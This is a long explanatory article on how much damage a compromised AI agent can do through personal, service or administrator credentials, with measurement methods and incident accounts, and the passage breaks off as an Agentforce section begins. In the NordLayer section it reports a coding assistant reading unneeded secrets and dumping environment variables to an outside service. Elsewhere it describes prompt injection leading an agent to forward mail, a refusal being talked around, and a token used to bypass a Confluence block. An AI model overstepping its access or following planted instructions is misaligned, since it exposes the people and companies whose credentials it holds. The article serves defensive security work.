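# How much damage a compromised AI agent can do with a personal account, a service account or administrator access

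## What is the blast radius of an agent's credential?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies connect agents to customer databases, mailboxes and other business systems. Each connection needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or signed-in session that the system accepts as proof of who is acting. The credential often allows far more than the task requires. Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to correct the phone numbers of four customers. The agent works through the employee's account, which can also export the whole customer database because the employee needs to do that for a quarterly report. If the agent sent an export command, the database would carry it out, even though the employee asked only for the corrections.

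Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything an attacker could read, change or destroy through one compromised credential or agent, including anything that first access lets them reach. In the example, the blast radius includes every record the account can export, and possibly other systems, since customer notes sometimes contain passwords to them.

Blast radius is separate from the chance of compromise. A better email filter makes a malicious message less likely to reach the agent, but the agent can still use its export right. Removing that right reduces the harm an attack can do without making an attack less likely. The two are slightly related, because a credential that gives more access is more useful to a thief. But a company can work out much of the blast radius from its own permission settings, while the chance of compromise depends on attackers and on how a language model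 behaves. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a safeguard which correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

### Keys, sessions, tokens and scopes

A system that receives a request has to check separately who is asking (authentication) and whether that party may do what it asks (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority from the person it works for to take a particular action.

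The most familiar credential is the password, but programs more often use an API key, a long secret string that one program sends to another's application programming interface (API), the part of a system that receives requests from software. The receiving system accepts the key from whoever sends it, so it cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder with a copy, or from the same agent following instructions that a stranger planted. A signed-in session works similarly. After someone signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data in the browser and accepts it in place of the password until the session ends. An agent that operates a browser where the employee has already signed in needs no password of its own.

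OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. This permission, called an OAuth grant, gives the application an access token, a usually short-lived key that it presents to the system. The application often also gets a refresh token, a longer-lived key that it uses to obtain new access tokens. Scopes are named limits on what the application may do with a token, such as reading files or sending email.

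### From the click on "allow" to the customer database

For the four phone numbers, a typical OAuth grant works like this:

1. The employee chooses to connect the customer database in the agent application's settings. The application sends her browser to the database provider's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, along with the scopes it wants: say, one for reading customer records and one for changing them.
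2. The authorization server asks her to sign in, unless she already has. Her password goes to the provider, and the agent application never receives it. A page then shows the application's name and the scopes, and she clicks "allow".
3. The server records the grant and returns her browser to the application with a one-time code. The application exchanges the code, usually together with proof of its own identity, for an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
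4. She types her request. The language model selects a tool for updating records and fills in a customer number and a new phone number. The software around the model attaches the access token and sends the request to the database.
5. The database checks that the token is genuine and current, that its scopes cover a change to customer records, and normally that the employee herself may make such a change. Then it writes the new number.
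6. Once the access token expires, the application can use the refresh token to get another without a further click, for a period that depends on the provider.

No step compares the request with the task, and the database has no record that the employee had only four customers in mind. Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the task's purpose, which documents it concerns, how many calls it should take, or that access should end when the work is finished. By clicking "allow" to fix four phone numbers, the employee has therefore let the agent change any customer record that she can change. The reading scope may also permit a bulk export, depending on how the provider defined it, and the consent page may not make that clear.

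### Whose account it is, and how much it can do

An agent's credential may be for a personal account, which belongs to one person. This is usually an employee's work account, as in the steps above, but sometimes a private account outside the employer's control. A service account is one that a company creates for software, with its own permissions and no human owner who signs in with it. Administrator access includes rights to change users, permissions, settings or whole data stores, as well as work with records. It is standing access if it stays usable even when no task is under way.

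These arrangements overlap, because "personal" and "service" describe whose account it is, while "administrator" describes how powerful it is. If the head of IT connects an agent to her everyday account and that account has administrator rights, the agent has both a personal account and administrator access. A service account can also hold administrator rights, and its name may not show it. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, describes a tool meant to read one user's documents that connects to the document store through a privileged account that can open everybody's. An OAuth grant fits into any of these arrangements, since it passes on some or all of the rights of the account behind it.

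### Theft, hijacking and mistakes

An agent's access can do damage if someone steals the credential, someone hijacks the agent through text it reads, or the agent makes a mistake. A mistake requires no attacker, and only theft requires the credential to leave the agent.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that a user pastes into a chat spreads into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, any of which an intruder might later read. With a copy of the key, the intruder can send requests from his own machine, bypassing whatever the developers built around the agent, such as a short list of tools or a pop-up that asks for approval. He is then restricted only by the limits on the credential and the defences of the system that accepts it. Some systems tie a token to a cryptographic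 key, so that the token alone is useless.

An attacker can hijack an agent without stealing its credential, usually through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In OWASP's example, a company gives an assistant access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the tool the developer picked can also send messages. An attacker emails instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it, and the assistant does so with its own valid credential. OWASP lists several ways to prevent this, including a tool that can only read mail, an OAuth session with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. The read-only scope works even if the model tries to follow the malicious instructions.

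An agent can also do the same damage by mistake, without an attacker. An agent asked to update four records might write a filter that matches four thousand, and the database will change them all if it permits the update. A hijacking can also lead to credential theft, for example when planted text tells an agent to print its own API key.

Because the routes differ, a defence against one can do very little about another. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault, which keeps the credential away from the model and attaches it to a request only as the request leaves for the right address. In 16 checks, they looked for the secret in places such as environment variables, files and request headers, and sent requests to outside services that echo back what they receive. All 16 came out as they had predicted, but this was a small test by the company that makes the product. Their ratings of the remaining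 danger are more useful. They scored each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25. They judged that the vault cuts the danger of a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and the danger of someone reusing a long-lived token from 20 to 8. The score for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a token with write access can still be used to write when it is hidden. These scores are opinions, not measurements, but a vendor has little reason to understate what its product achieves.

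### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. It applies whatever the cause of the failure, so it covers all three routes. The sales agent would have the right to change one field in four records, and no right to export.

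Least privilege is awkward to apply to agents because the permissions a task needs are easy to identify only after reading the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user telling an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, that the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but would block access to the rest of GitLab and the rest of the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that rule before the user gave the instruction. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change again, and by now the agent has read text from outside that might influence any program choosing the new permissions.

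Least privilege also leaves a gap, which Hardy (1988) illustrated in *The Confused Deputy* with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler could also write to its own directory, which held its statistics on language use and the system's billing file. When a user chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, give a simpler version in which updating the billing file is part of the compiler's job.

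A confused deputy is a program that a caller induces to use authority the caller lacks. Hardy's compiler did not need to write to the billing file, so tighter rights would have protected the billing records. But it did need to write to its statistics file, and a user could have named that file instead, so the weakness would have remained. It arose because the compiler held authority from both the user and the system, and the request did not indicate which applied. The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each carry the right to use one particular object. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a right to write to the billing file, which the user did not have.

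Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The agent is the deputy, and a stranger can use the employee's authority by writing instructions in an email the agent reads. The comparison holds up well, except that the stranger only has to write a persuasive sentence, whereas Hardy's user had to know the name of a file.

### What changes when a model picks the steps

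A fixed script can hold an over-broad credential for years without incident. If the script only updates phone numbers, its permission to export data goes unused until somebody steals the credential, alters the code or finds a bug. With an agent, any decision the model makes could use that extra permission, provided one of the agent's tools can exercise it. The agent chooses its own sequence of actions while reading emails, web pages and customer notes that outsiders may have written. Developers cannot simply forbid it to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that an agent summarising one issue may be right to look at a second issue that the first mentions.

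Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which an agent was investigating a server. Its model reliably refused requests to open the file that stores password data. After a few attempts, however, it agreed to analyse a map of a running program's memory, which sounded like ordinary forensic work. An operating system rule blocked the action anyway. This is one anecdote, and Okta sells the software that enforced the rule, but it shows why a model's refusal is a poor substitute for withholding permission. Agents still differ from ordinary software only in degree, since Hardy's compiler was misused even though it was a fixed program that did exactly what its code told it to do.

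OWASP's Excessive Agency category covers this combination of authority and unreliable judgement. It includes damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whether the cause is hijacking or a mistake. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, with the same main causes as before: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if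 such attacks were rare. OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's defences and restricting what the model can reach, which makes sense under either explanation.

A separate OWASP list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), includes Identity and Privilege Abuse. *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), numbers this risk ASI03 and describes it as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. In the presentation's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site that stores software projects. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent with few rights of its own, and an attacker then gets that agent to publish or delete a private project. Estimating the second agent's blast radius from its assigned permissions would have missed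 this danger, because they never included the GitHub token.

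## How is the blast radius worked out?

An agent's own list of permissions is only the start of the calculation, since the second agent's list in Sotiropoulos's example doesn't include the leaked GitHub token. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also counts the files and networks open to an agent, the tokens that other programs pass to it, and any service that will act for it. To work out the blast radius, a company has to list every action the credential permits, apply the platform's rule for combining the agent's rights with the user's, and add any other systems that can be reached through the first one. It also has to mark which actions it could undo and record how long the access lasts.

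### Listing what the credential permits

Each line of the list pairs a resource with an action, such as "change opportunities" (possible sales) or "export contacts" (people) in a sales database. Cloud providers have already sorted some actions by type. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries*, for example, divides actions on Amazon's cloud platform into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. However, the name of a permission is a poor guide to what it covers. According to Microsoft, "User.ReadWrite.All" lets an application not only read and change user profiles but also create users, delete them and reset their passwords.

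The next step is to find the effective permissions. On Microsoft's platform, an application that acts for a signed-in user can do only what its own permission and the user's rights both allow. An application that runs without a user can do everything its permission covers. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* illustrates this with the permission "User.ReadWrite.All". If an ordinary employee has signed in, the application can update only her own profile. If an application administrator has signed in, or the application runs without a user, it can update everyone's. Other platforms may combine rights differently, so the rule has to come from the provider's documentation.

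A thief with a copy of the token can bypass the agent's tools, so it is worth keeping a longer list for theft and a shorter one for hijacking and mistakes, which are limited to what the tools can do.

### Following one system into the next

Secondary reach comes from credentials and reset links in the data the agent can read. *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it* (Ramnath, 2026) describes a coding agent that can write to a code repository and has a token for the system that builds and releases software, plus API keys for the servers. The repository may contain passwords from other projects, the token lets the agent change what the company releases, and the keys give it access to the live systems. Ramnath works for 1Password, which sells a product that replaces such credentials, but the example is convincing without sales figures.

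One such step can account for nearly all the damage. *TAC* (2023), a paper on detecting cloud misconfigurations, describes a breach in which an attacker used an over-permissive role on a cloud server to take on a second role that could open the stored data. The breach exposed more than 100 million customer records. Reviewing only the first role's own storage rights would not have shown that those records were at risk.

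For a customer database, this step means searching notes and attachments for keys and passwords, as attackers did in 2025 with records they stole through Drift, a sales chat application. For a mailbox, it means finding out which services send password resets there. Each credential found then needs its own list of the actions it permits.

Some secondary reach involves no password. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data but still have authority to approve somebody else's access to it. An agent can also pass on a malicious instruction by writing it somewhere that a more powerful agent reads. Parisel treats such a connection as possible influence, not as proof that the first agent can command the second. A company can likewise mark these entries as possible and check what the second agent does with the text.

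### What can the company undo, and how long does access last?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that allow only a costly remedy, and those that allow no remedy. Changing a phone number can be reversed exactly if the database keeps the old number. If the agent emails a customer a price that is too low, the company cannot unsend the email, but it can send a correction and perhaps honour the lower price.

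In a security review, reading data belongs among the irreversible actions whenever the data is confidential and the agent or thief has some way to send it out. If an attacker sends a contact list to an outside address, the company cannot get it back. The paper puts reading in its first class, as an action that leaves nothing to undo, because reading changes nothing in the database. That makes sense for the paper's purpose, since it is concerned with users who change their instructions while an agent is working.

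Whether deleted data can be recovered depends on the platform. In Salesforce, a widely used customer database, the permission "Bulk API Hard Delete" lets a user delete records without sending them to the recycle bin, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or alter recovery material, or shorten the time a company keeps it. If the agent's credential can do any of these things, the company should treat every "restorable" entry on its list as lost.

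The final thing to record is how long the agent's access could continue, which depends on the longest-lived credential it holds. Access tokens on Microsoft's platform usually expire in an hour, but the agent may also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer.

### Why a count of records misleads

Counting the records an account can read can underestimate its blast radius. Suppose one account can only read a million rows, while another can read none but can change permissions. The count gives the second account a blast radius of zero, even though its holder could grant itself access to the million rows, lock out colleagues, and create a new account that keeps working after the company cancels the original credential.

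Salesforce has permissions of this kind. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains that "Modify All Data" makes a user a full data administrator, while "Manage Users" makes them a full user administrator who can add, remove or reconfigure any user. A third permission, "Assign Permission Sets", lets its holder give a user a ready-made bundle of rights. A sensible entry for such a right lists everything that the assignable permissions could open, even if the account can't open any of it now.

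Some rows also matter more than others. One customer note containing a working server password may matter more than 10,000 business phone numbers. Row counts are useful mainly for comparing accounts that can do the same things to the same kind of record.

### A worked example with invented figures

At a hypothetical company, an agent needs 15 minutes a week to update 25 sales opportunities. A limited service account would let it reach 4,000 opportunities, a sales manager's account 8,000 opportunities and 60,000 contacts, and an administrator's account 40,000 opportunities and 200,000 contacts.

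Multiplying the number of records by the hours per week the credential works adds time to the measure and gives a result in record-hours. The task itself needs 25 records for a quarter of an hour, or 6.25 record-hours. The table compares standing access, which works for all 168 hours of the week, with a single one-hour token each week and no refresh token.

| Account | Records in reach | Multiple of the 25 needed | Record-hours, one-hour token | Record-hours, standing access | Also in reach |
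|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Limited service account | 4,000 | 160 | 4,000 | 672,000 | Anything in the opportunities' notes |
| Sales manager's account | 68,000 | 2,720 | 68,000 | 11,424,000 | A mailbox and shared files |
| Administrator's account | 240,000 | 9,600 | 240,000 | 40,320,000 | 300 user accounts and all permissions |

Even the limited account reaches 3,975 opportunities that the agent has no reason to touch that week. The administrator's account is far more dangerous than the manager's, much more so than the record count suggests, which is only about three and a half times as high. The manager's mailbox may receive reset links for other services, which is serious, but as the last column shows, the administrator can take over any of the 300 accounts, including the manager's.

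### What record-hours leave out

The closest published measure to record-hours is "authority-time", which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* for testing agents that borrow extra rights during a task. They add up the extra authority an agent has at each moment of the task. They weight authority by the power of each operation, using illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and don't directly count records. They warn that limiting this total restricts exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds.

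The 168-fold difference in the table measures how much of the week a stolen credential would work. It doesn't predict how much the company will lose. If an attacker can export all 4,000 opportunities in a minute, a stolen one-hour token permits the same theft as a stolen standing credential.

A shorter token life helps most against a thief who finds the token in an old log. It helps much less against prompt injection, because the agent reads the malicious text while its token is valid. If the agent runs for only 15 minutes a week, standing access adds little to the time in which a stranger could hijack it. An attacker who is present during a job can use the credential straight away, even if it is limited to that job. Ramnath therefore goes too far in writing that such a credential leaves no opportunity to move to other systems because it has expired by the time anyone could use it.

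Record-hours can rank a less dangerous account above a more dangerous one. The standing service account scores 672,000, and the administrator with a one-hour token scores 240,000. But an hour is plenty of time to create a second administrator account, which would outlast the token. A company should look at the permitted actions and the duration separately before calculating record-hours.

### From reach to expected loss

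Expected loss is the average loss over a period, usually a year. For each route to damage, multiply its chance by the part of the damage that the company cannot recover, then add the results:

expected loss = sum over all routes of [chance × (severity − recovery)]

The routes are theft of the credential, hijacking of the agent and mistakes. If a hijacking leads to theft, it should count once.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses the same idea of loss after recovery to price each action. If an agent makes a purchase worth *v* and the company can recover a fraction *r* of it, the price is based on *v*(1 − *r*). A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract therefore get different prices, although a simple tally would count each as one action.

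This example applies the formula to the limited service account, again with invented figures. A mistake that overwrites all 4,000 opportunities would cost $80,000, but a backup would save $72,000. With a 5% yearly chance, the expected loss is $400. A thief copying the same records would also cause $80,000 in damage, none of it recoverable, so a 2% chance gives $1,600. A hijacking with the same result and a 3% chance gives $2,400. The total is $4,400 a year. If theft and hijacking are each one-tenth as likely, the total drops to $800, and few companies have the data to choose between the two estimates.

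An organisation can find the permitted actions, the number of records and the token's lifetime in its settings. A practice restore shows how much a backup recovers and how long that takes. The organisation can estimate the rate of mistakes by running the agent on a copy of the database. It can observe only part of the secondary reach, because a search for passwords in customer notes will miss some.

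The chances of theft and hijacking are mostly guesses. A company can test how often a planted instruction fools its agent, but it can't test how many attackers will try. The cost of a leak is also hard to predict, since it depends on what the thief does with the data and how customers react. The formula is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for producing a budget figure. In the example, moving the agent from the manager's account to the service account cuts the number of records it can reach by a factor of 17 and removes its access to the mailbox, whatever the chance of an attack.

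The average loss also understates the damage in bad cases. In Mohammadi's simulation, a purchase leaves 25% of its value unrecovered on average, but the system counts 52% as exposure because losses exceed that level only about one time in twenty. Fifty purchasing agents each have a $50,000 limit per order, and the company tolerates $250,000 of total exposure. When one price alert prompts all the agents to buy, every order passes its own check, but total exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, it was 48 times the tolerance.

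A shared running total kept the simulated company within its tolerance as long as the prices were right, and Mohammadi calls setting those prices the central open problem. When several database agents read the same poisoned customer note, adding up their expected losses gives the correct average but doesn't show that they could all fail at the same time.

### How published measures compare

*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) measures how permissive a policy is by counting the requests it allows. The count is exact, and the method can also show how many requests one policy allows that another blocks. But reading one contact and creating an administrator would each count as one request.

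*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* (2022) counts the data stores open to an attacker who has compromised a given number of users. Finding the worst group of users is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly), so the paper uses an approximation. This problem doesn't arise with a single agent's credential, because there is no group to choose.

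Weighting permissions partly corrects the problem with counting them. Parkinson and colleagues weight by the type of operation, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) weights permissions 3, 2 or 1 by risk. But if you add up the weights, enough minor rights still outweigh a major one. For example, ten read rights weighted 1 each total 10, which is more than one administrative right weighted 9.

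*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) avoids this for rights over settings in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Its score counts only an account's strongest right of each type and works much like a three-digit number. Rights to write set the hundreds, rights to trigger actions set the tens, and rights to read set the units. The smallest writing right scores 100, while the largest action and reading rights together reach only 99. This fits the point about the million readable rows better, although the ranking still depends on weights that Parisel chose.

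Parisel scores access to data separately, on a scale up to 1, by how far apart an account's rights lie in the company's hierarchy. An account that can read data in two divisions that share only the top level scores 1/2, and one that can also write data there scores 1. If the two areas share a parent one level down, the scores fall to 1/8 and 1/4. The measure works well for finding accounts that cross from testing into live systems or between countries. It doesn't capture differences below the level of a subscription, Azure's basic unit for grouping resources. If the invented company kept its whole customer database in one subscription, an account that could read and change 4,000 records would score the same as one with that access to 240,000.

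Attack graphs are the best published help with working out secondary reach. Microsoft's security portal can start from a compromised account or device and draw possible paths to the targets a company has marked as critical. It follows at most seven steps, or five within the cloud and three where a path combines cloud and on-premises systems. It covers only known attack techniques. A password typed into a customer note would probably not appear in the graph unless another tool had already found it.

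BloodHound, a similar product from the security company SpecterOps, calculates an "impact", the number or share of accounts and other objects that an attacker could compromise along such paths. It also calculates an "exposure", the number or share of accounts with a path to a company's most critical systems. Impact is the figure closest to the blast radius of one agent's credential. Neither figure includes the effect of backups or how long the agent's token lasts, so a company has to account for those separately.

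## What is exposed when an agent uses an employee's account?

The way an employee connects an agent determines how much of her access it gets. She might click "allow" on an OAuth grant, or let the agent operate a browser or computer where she is signed in. She might also build an agent for colleagues that runs on her credentials, or connect company data to a private account that her employer doesn't control.

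| Arrangement | What the agent inherits | What still limits it | Name in the company's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-in browser or computer | Every site with an open session, plus files and keys on the computer | The employee's rights and the agent's own software | The employee's |
| OAuth grant | The parts of the account that the scopes cover | The scopes and the employee's rights | The employee's, and on some platforms the application's too |
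| Shared agent on its creator's credentials | The creator's access, even when a colleague is asking | The creator's rights and the agent's tools | Usually the creator's |
| Private account connected to company data | Whatever the employee connects or uploads | The scopes and her rights, for connected data | The employee's, or none for files she uploads by hand |

### A signed-in browser or computer

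If an employee has her email, the customer database and the payroll site open, an agent operating her browser can use all three, even if she only asked it to correct phone numbers. She sees no consent page listing scopes, because each site treats the agent's clicks as hers. The agent can do anything she can do on those sites, except that some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, and the agent's developers may block certain sites or require approval for certain actions.

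Coding agents on a developer's computer also run with the developer's access to source code, databases and production systems (the live systems that customers use), according to Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement* (2026), an article about a security company's product launch. The dangers it lists are a destructive command, a secret pasted into the conversation, and a file read far outside the project.

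A file inside the project can also expose far more than the task needs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer, which sells security software to businesses, found with its own monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the GitLab token it needed. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

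Later the assistant opened a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the file, so it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they run. This exposed more passwords. The assistant then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

TechRadar reports no misuse of these passwords, and sending a password to an AI provider is less serious than publishing it. But the task needed only one GitLab token, and the assistant could also reach the human resources system. Nobody attacked the assistant or gave it a malicious instruction. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have prevented the first leak, but not the second, which came from settings elsewhere on the computer.

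In another NordLayer case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, a website where companies keep internal documents. The company's official connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Limiting an agent's official connection achieves little if the employee can create a token that bypasses the limit, so the company would also have to restrict those tokens in Confluence.

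### OAuth grants and shared agents

An OAuth grant can give an agent much less access than a signed-in browser does, such as access to only a calendar. But employees approve an average of 88 grants each, 31 of which allow access to data, according to Nudge Security, which sells software for finding and controlling the applications employees use. These numbers cover all kinds of applications, not just AI agents.

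Nudge published figures on agents in November 2026, based on activity its software recorded in customers' systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, 74% of the organisations had at least one connection to Anthropic's products and 67% had one to OpenAI's. Most of these connections were OAuth grants. Google Workspace, Google's package of email, documents and calendars, was the system most often connected to each company's products.

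Employees also build agents inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools. Some platforms give each agent a dedicated bot account, but Nudge found that agents often used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built them, or a connection that a team shared. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median number of agents was seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations used at least two, so their security teams have more than one set of permission rules to check.

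Sharing such an agent can give colleagues access that they don't have. Suppose the sales manager from the invented company builds an agent that uses her credentials and shares it with a trainee who is allowed to see only ten customers. Unless the platform also checks the trainee's rights, he can ask the agent about any of the manager's 8,000 opportunities. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, and the trainee may not realise that he's seeing records he shouldn't.

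Nudge's figures are useful but hard to generalise from. The company's page on the previous edition, Nudge Security's *AI adoption in practice* (2026), says the data comes from direct observation, not surveys, so it doesn't depend on managers knowing what their staff have connected. But the organisations are all Nudge customers, and companies that buy software to find hidden AI tools may not be typical. Help Net Security gives neither the number of organisations nor the share of agents running on their creators' access, so "often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. Nudge also has a direct commercial interest, since in March 2026 it launched a product for discovering employees' agents.

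### Company data in a private account

Suppose an employee signs up for an AI assistant with her private email address and connects it to her work mailbox. For the company, this is an ordinary OAuth grant, still limited by its scopes and her own rights. But the conversations and copied documents are in a private account that the employer can't inspect or close. Anyone who breaks into that account could ask the assistant about her work email. A company rule requiring a second form of identification for work accounts wouldn't protect the private one.

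If the company blocks the connection, she may upload files by hand instead. The assistant then has copies of the files she chose but no continuing access to the mailbox. A compromised assistant could therefore do less damage, although the company can't get the copies back.

Employees often bypass the official process. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of employees and IT leaders by Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to accounts. Of the employees surveyed, 76% had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, though most knew they needed it. Sixty percent had felt pressure to use AI with sensitive information without knowing whether the rules allowed it. The survey didn't count private accounts separately, so the 76% includes people who connected an unapproved tool to a work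 account.

### How an "Allow All" grant led into Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel and Context.ai disclosed a breach that began with an OAuth grant to Context.ai's AI agent product. Vercel hosts websites and applications for other businesses.

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up for the consumer product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace.

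In March 2026 an intruder got into the Amazon cloud environment behind the product. Context.ai detected the intrusion, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and closed the environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens. The tokens were taken before the shutdown, so closing the environment didn't recover them.

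The attacker appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into an internal Vercel environment, where they listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

The companies haven't explained exactly how the attacker got from one step to the next. *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, suggests several ways the attacker could have got from the Workspace account to the internal systems: using the employee's sign-in to open other applications, finding passwords in email or files, or going through another connected tool.

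Vercel customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back. Trend Micro points out that this setting was off by default, so a developer had to turn it on for each database password or API key. The attacker read variables that were not marked sensitive. Borecraft (2026), a small website that followed the case, reports that Vercel said in April it had no evidence of access to the sensitive variables.

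Vercel also publishes software packages that many other companies build into their products, so tampering with those packages could have spread the attack much further. Vercel checked them with GitHub, Microsoft, npm (which distributes them) and the security company Socket, and found no sign of tampering. A seller on a criminal forum claimed to have Vercel's source code, internal tokens and about 580 employee records, but Trend Micro treats that claim as unverified.

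The dates are less certain than the order of events:

| Event | Date | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai releases the AI Office Suite | June 2025 | Context.ai confirms it |
| Vercel employee grants "Allow All" | Unknown | Neither company gives a date |
| Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | About February 2026 | Trend Micro calls it confirmed, but Context.ai's statement of April 19 doesn't mention it |
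| Intruder enters Context.ai's cloud environment | March 2026 | Context.ai confirms the intrusion and calls the token theft likely |
| Attacker takes over the Vercel employee's work account | March 2026 | Vercel confirms the takeover, but the date is Trend Micro's |
| Attacker reads customers' variables | March to April 2026 | Vercel confirms the reading, but the dates are Trend Micro's |
| OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | April 10, 2026 | One customer's post on X |
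| Both companies publish statements | April 19, 2026 | Both confirm it |
| Vercel closes the incident | October 16, 2026 | Vercel confirms it |

Early reports of this breach can be wrong about its length and scope. Trend Micro's April 20 analysis listed June 2024 as the confirmed date of the first compromise and concluded that the attack had lasted 22 months. The next day, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its claim that the exposure was platform-wide, because the attacker could read variables only within the customer teams whose access was compromised. Vercel's bulletin says that a limited subset of customers was affected, plus a small number found later, but gives no total.

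Even after the correction, the blast radius of a presentation tool included other companies' secrets. Trend Micro estimates, without giving a source, that one Vercel project commonly holds 10 to 30 variables. Even a few database passwords would let an attacker into systems whose owners had never used Context.ai.

The attack used a stolen token, so a model that resisted every malicious instruction wouldn't have prevented it. Narrower permissions probably would have. If the token had allowed the suite only to create new presentations, the thief would have had no obvious way to take over the account. Vercel could also have required an administrator to approve new applications. In their statements, Context.ai points to Vercel's settings and Vercel points to the compromise of Context.ai, but the attacker needed both weaknesses. The attacker also needed a way to get from one employee's account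 to customers' variables, which depended on Vercel's internal design, not on AI.

Context.ai's application had hundreds of users across many organisations, and Vercel warns that the compromise may have affected them too. A company that provides agents can hold tokens for many employees' accounts, which makes it a more attractive target than any single account.

### Leaks from Salesforce's Agentforce

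Researchers have also shown how a stranger could obtain customer records through an agent without stealing a credential. Two demonstrations involved Agentforce, Salesforce's product for running agents inside its customer database. Both used Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves what a visitor types into a form on a company's website as a record in Salesforce.

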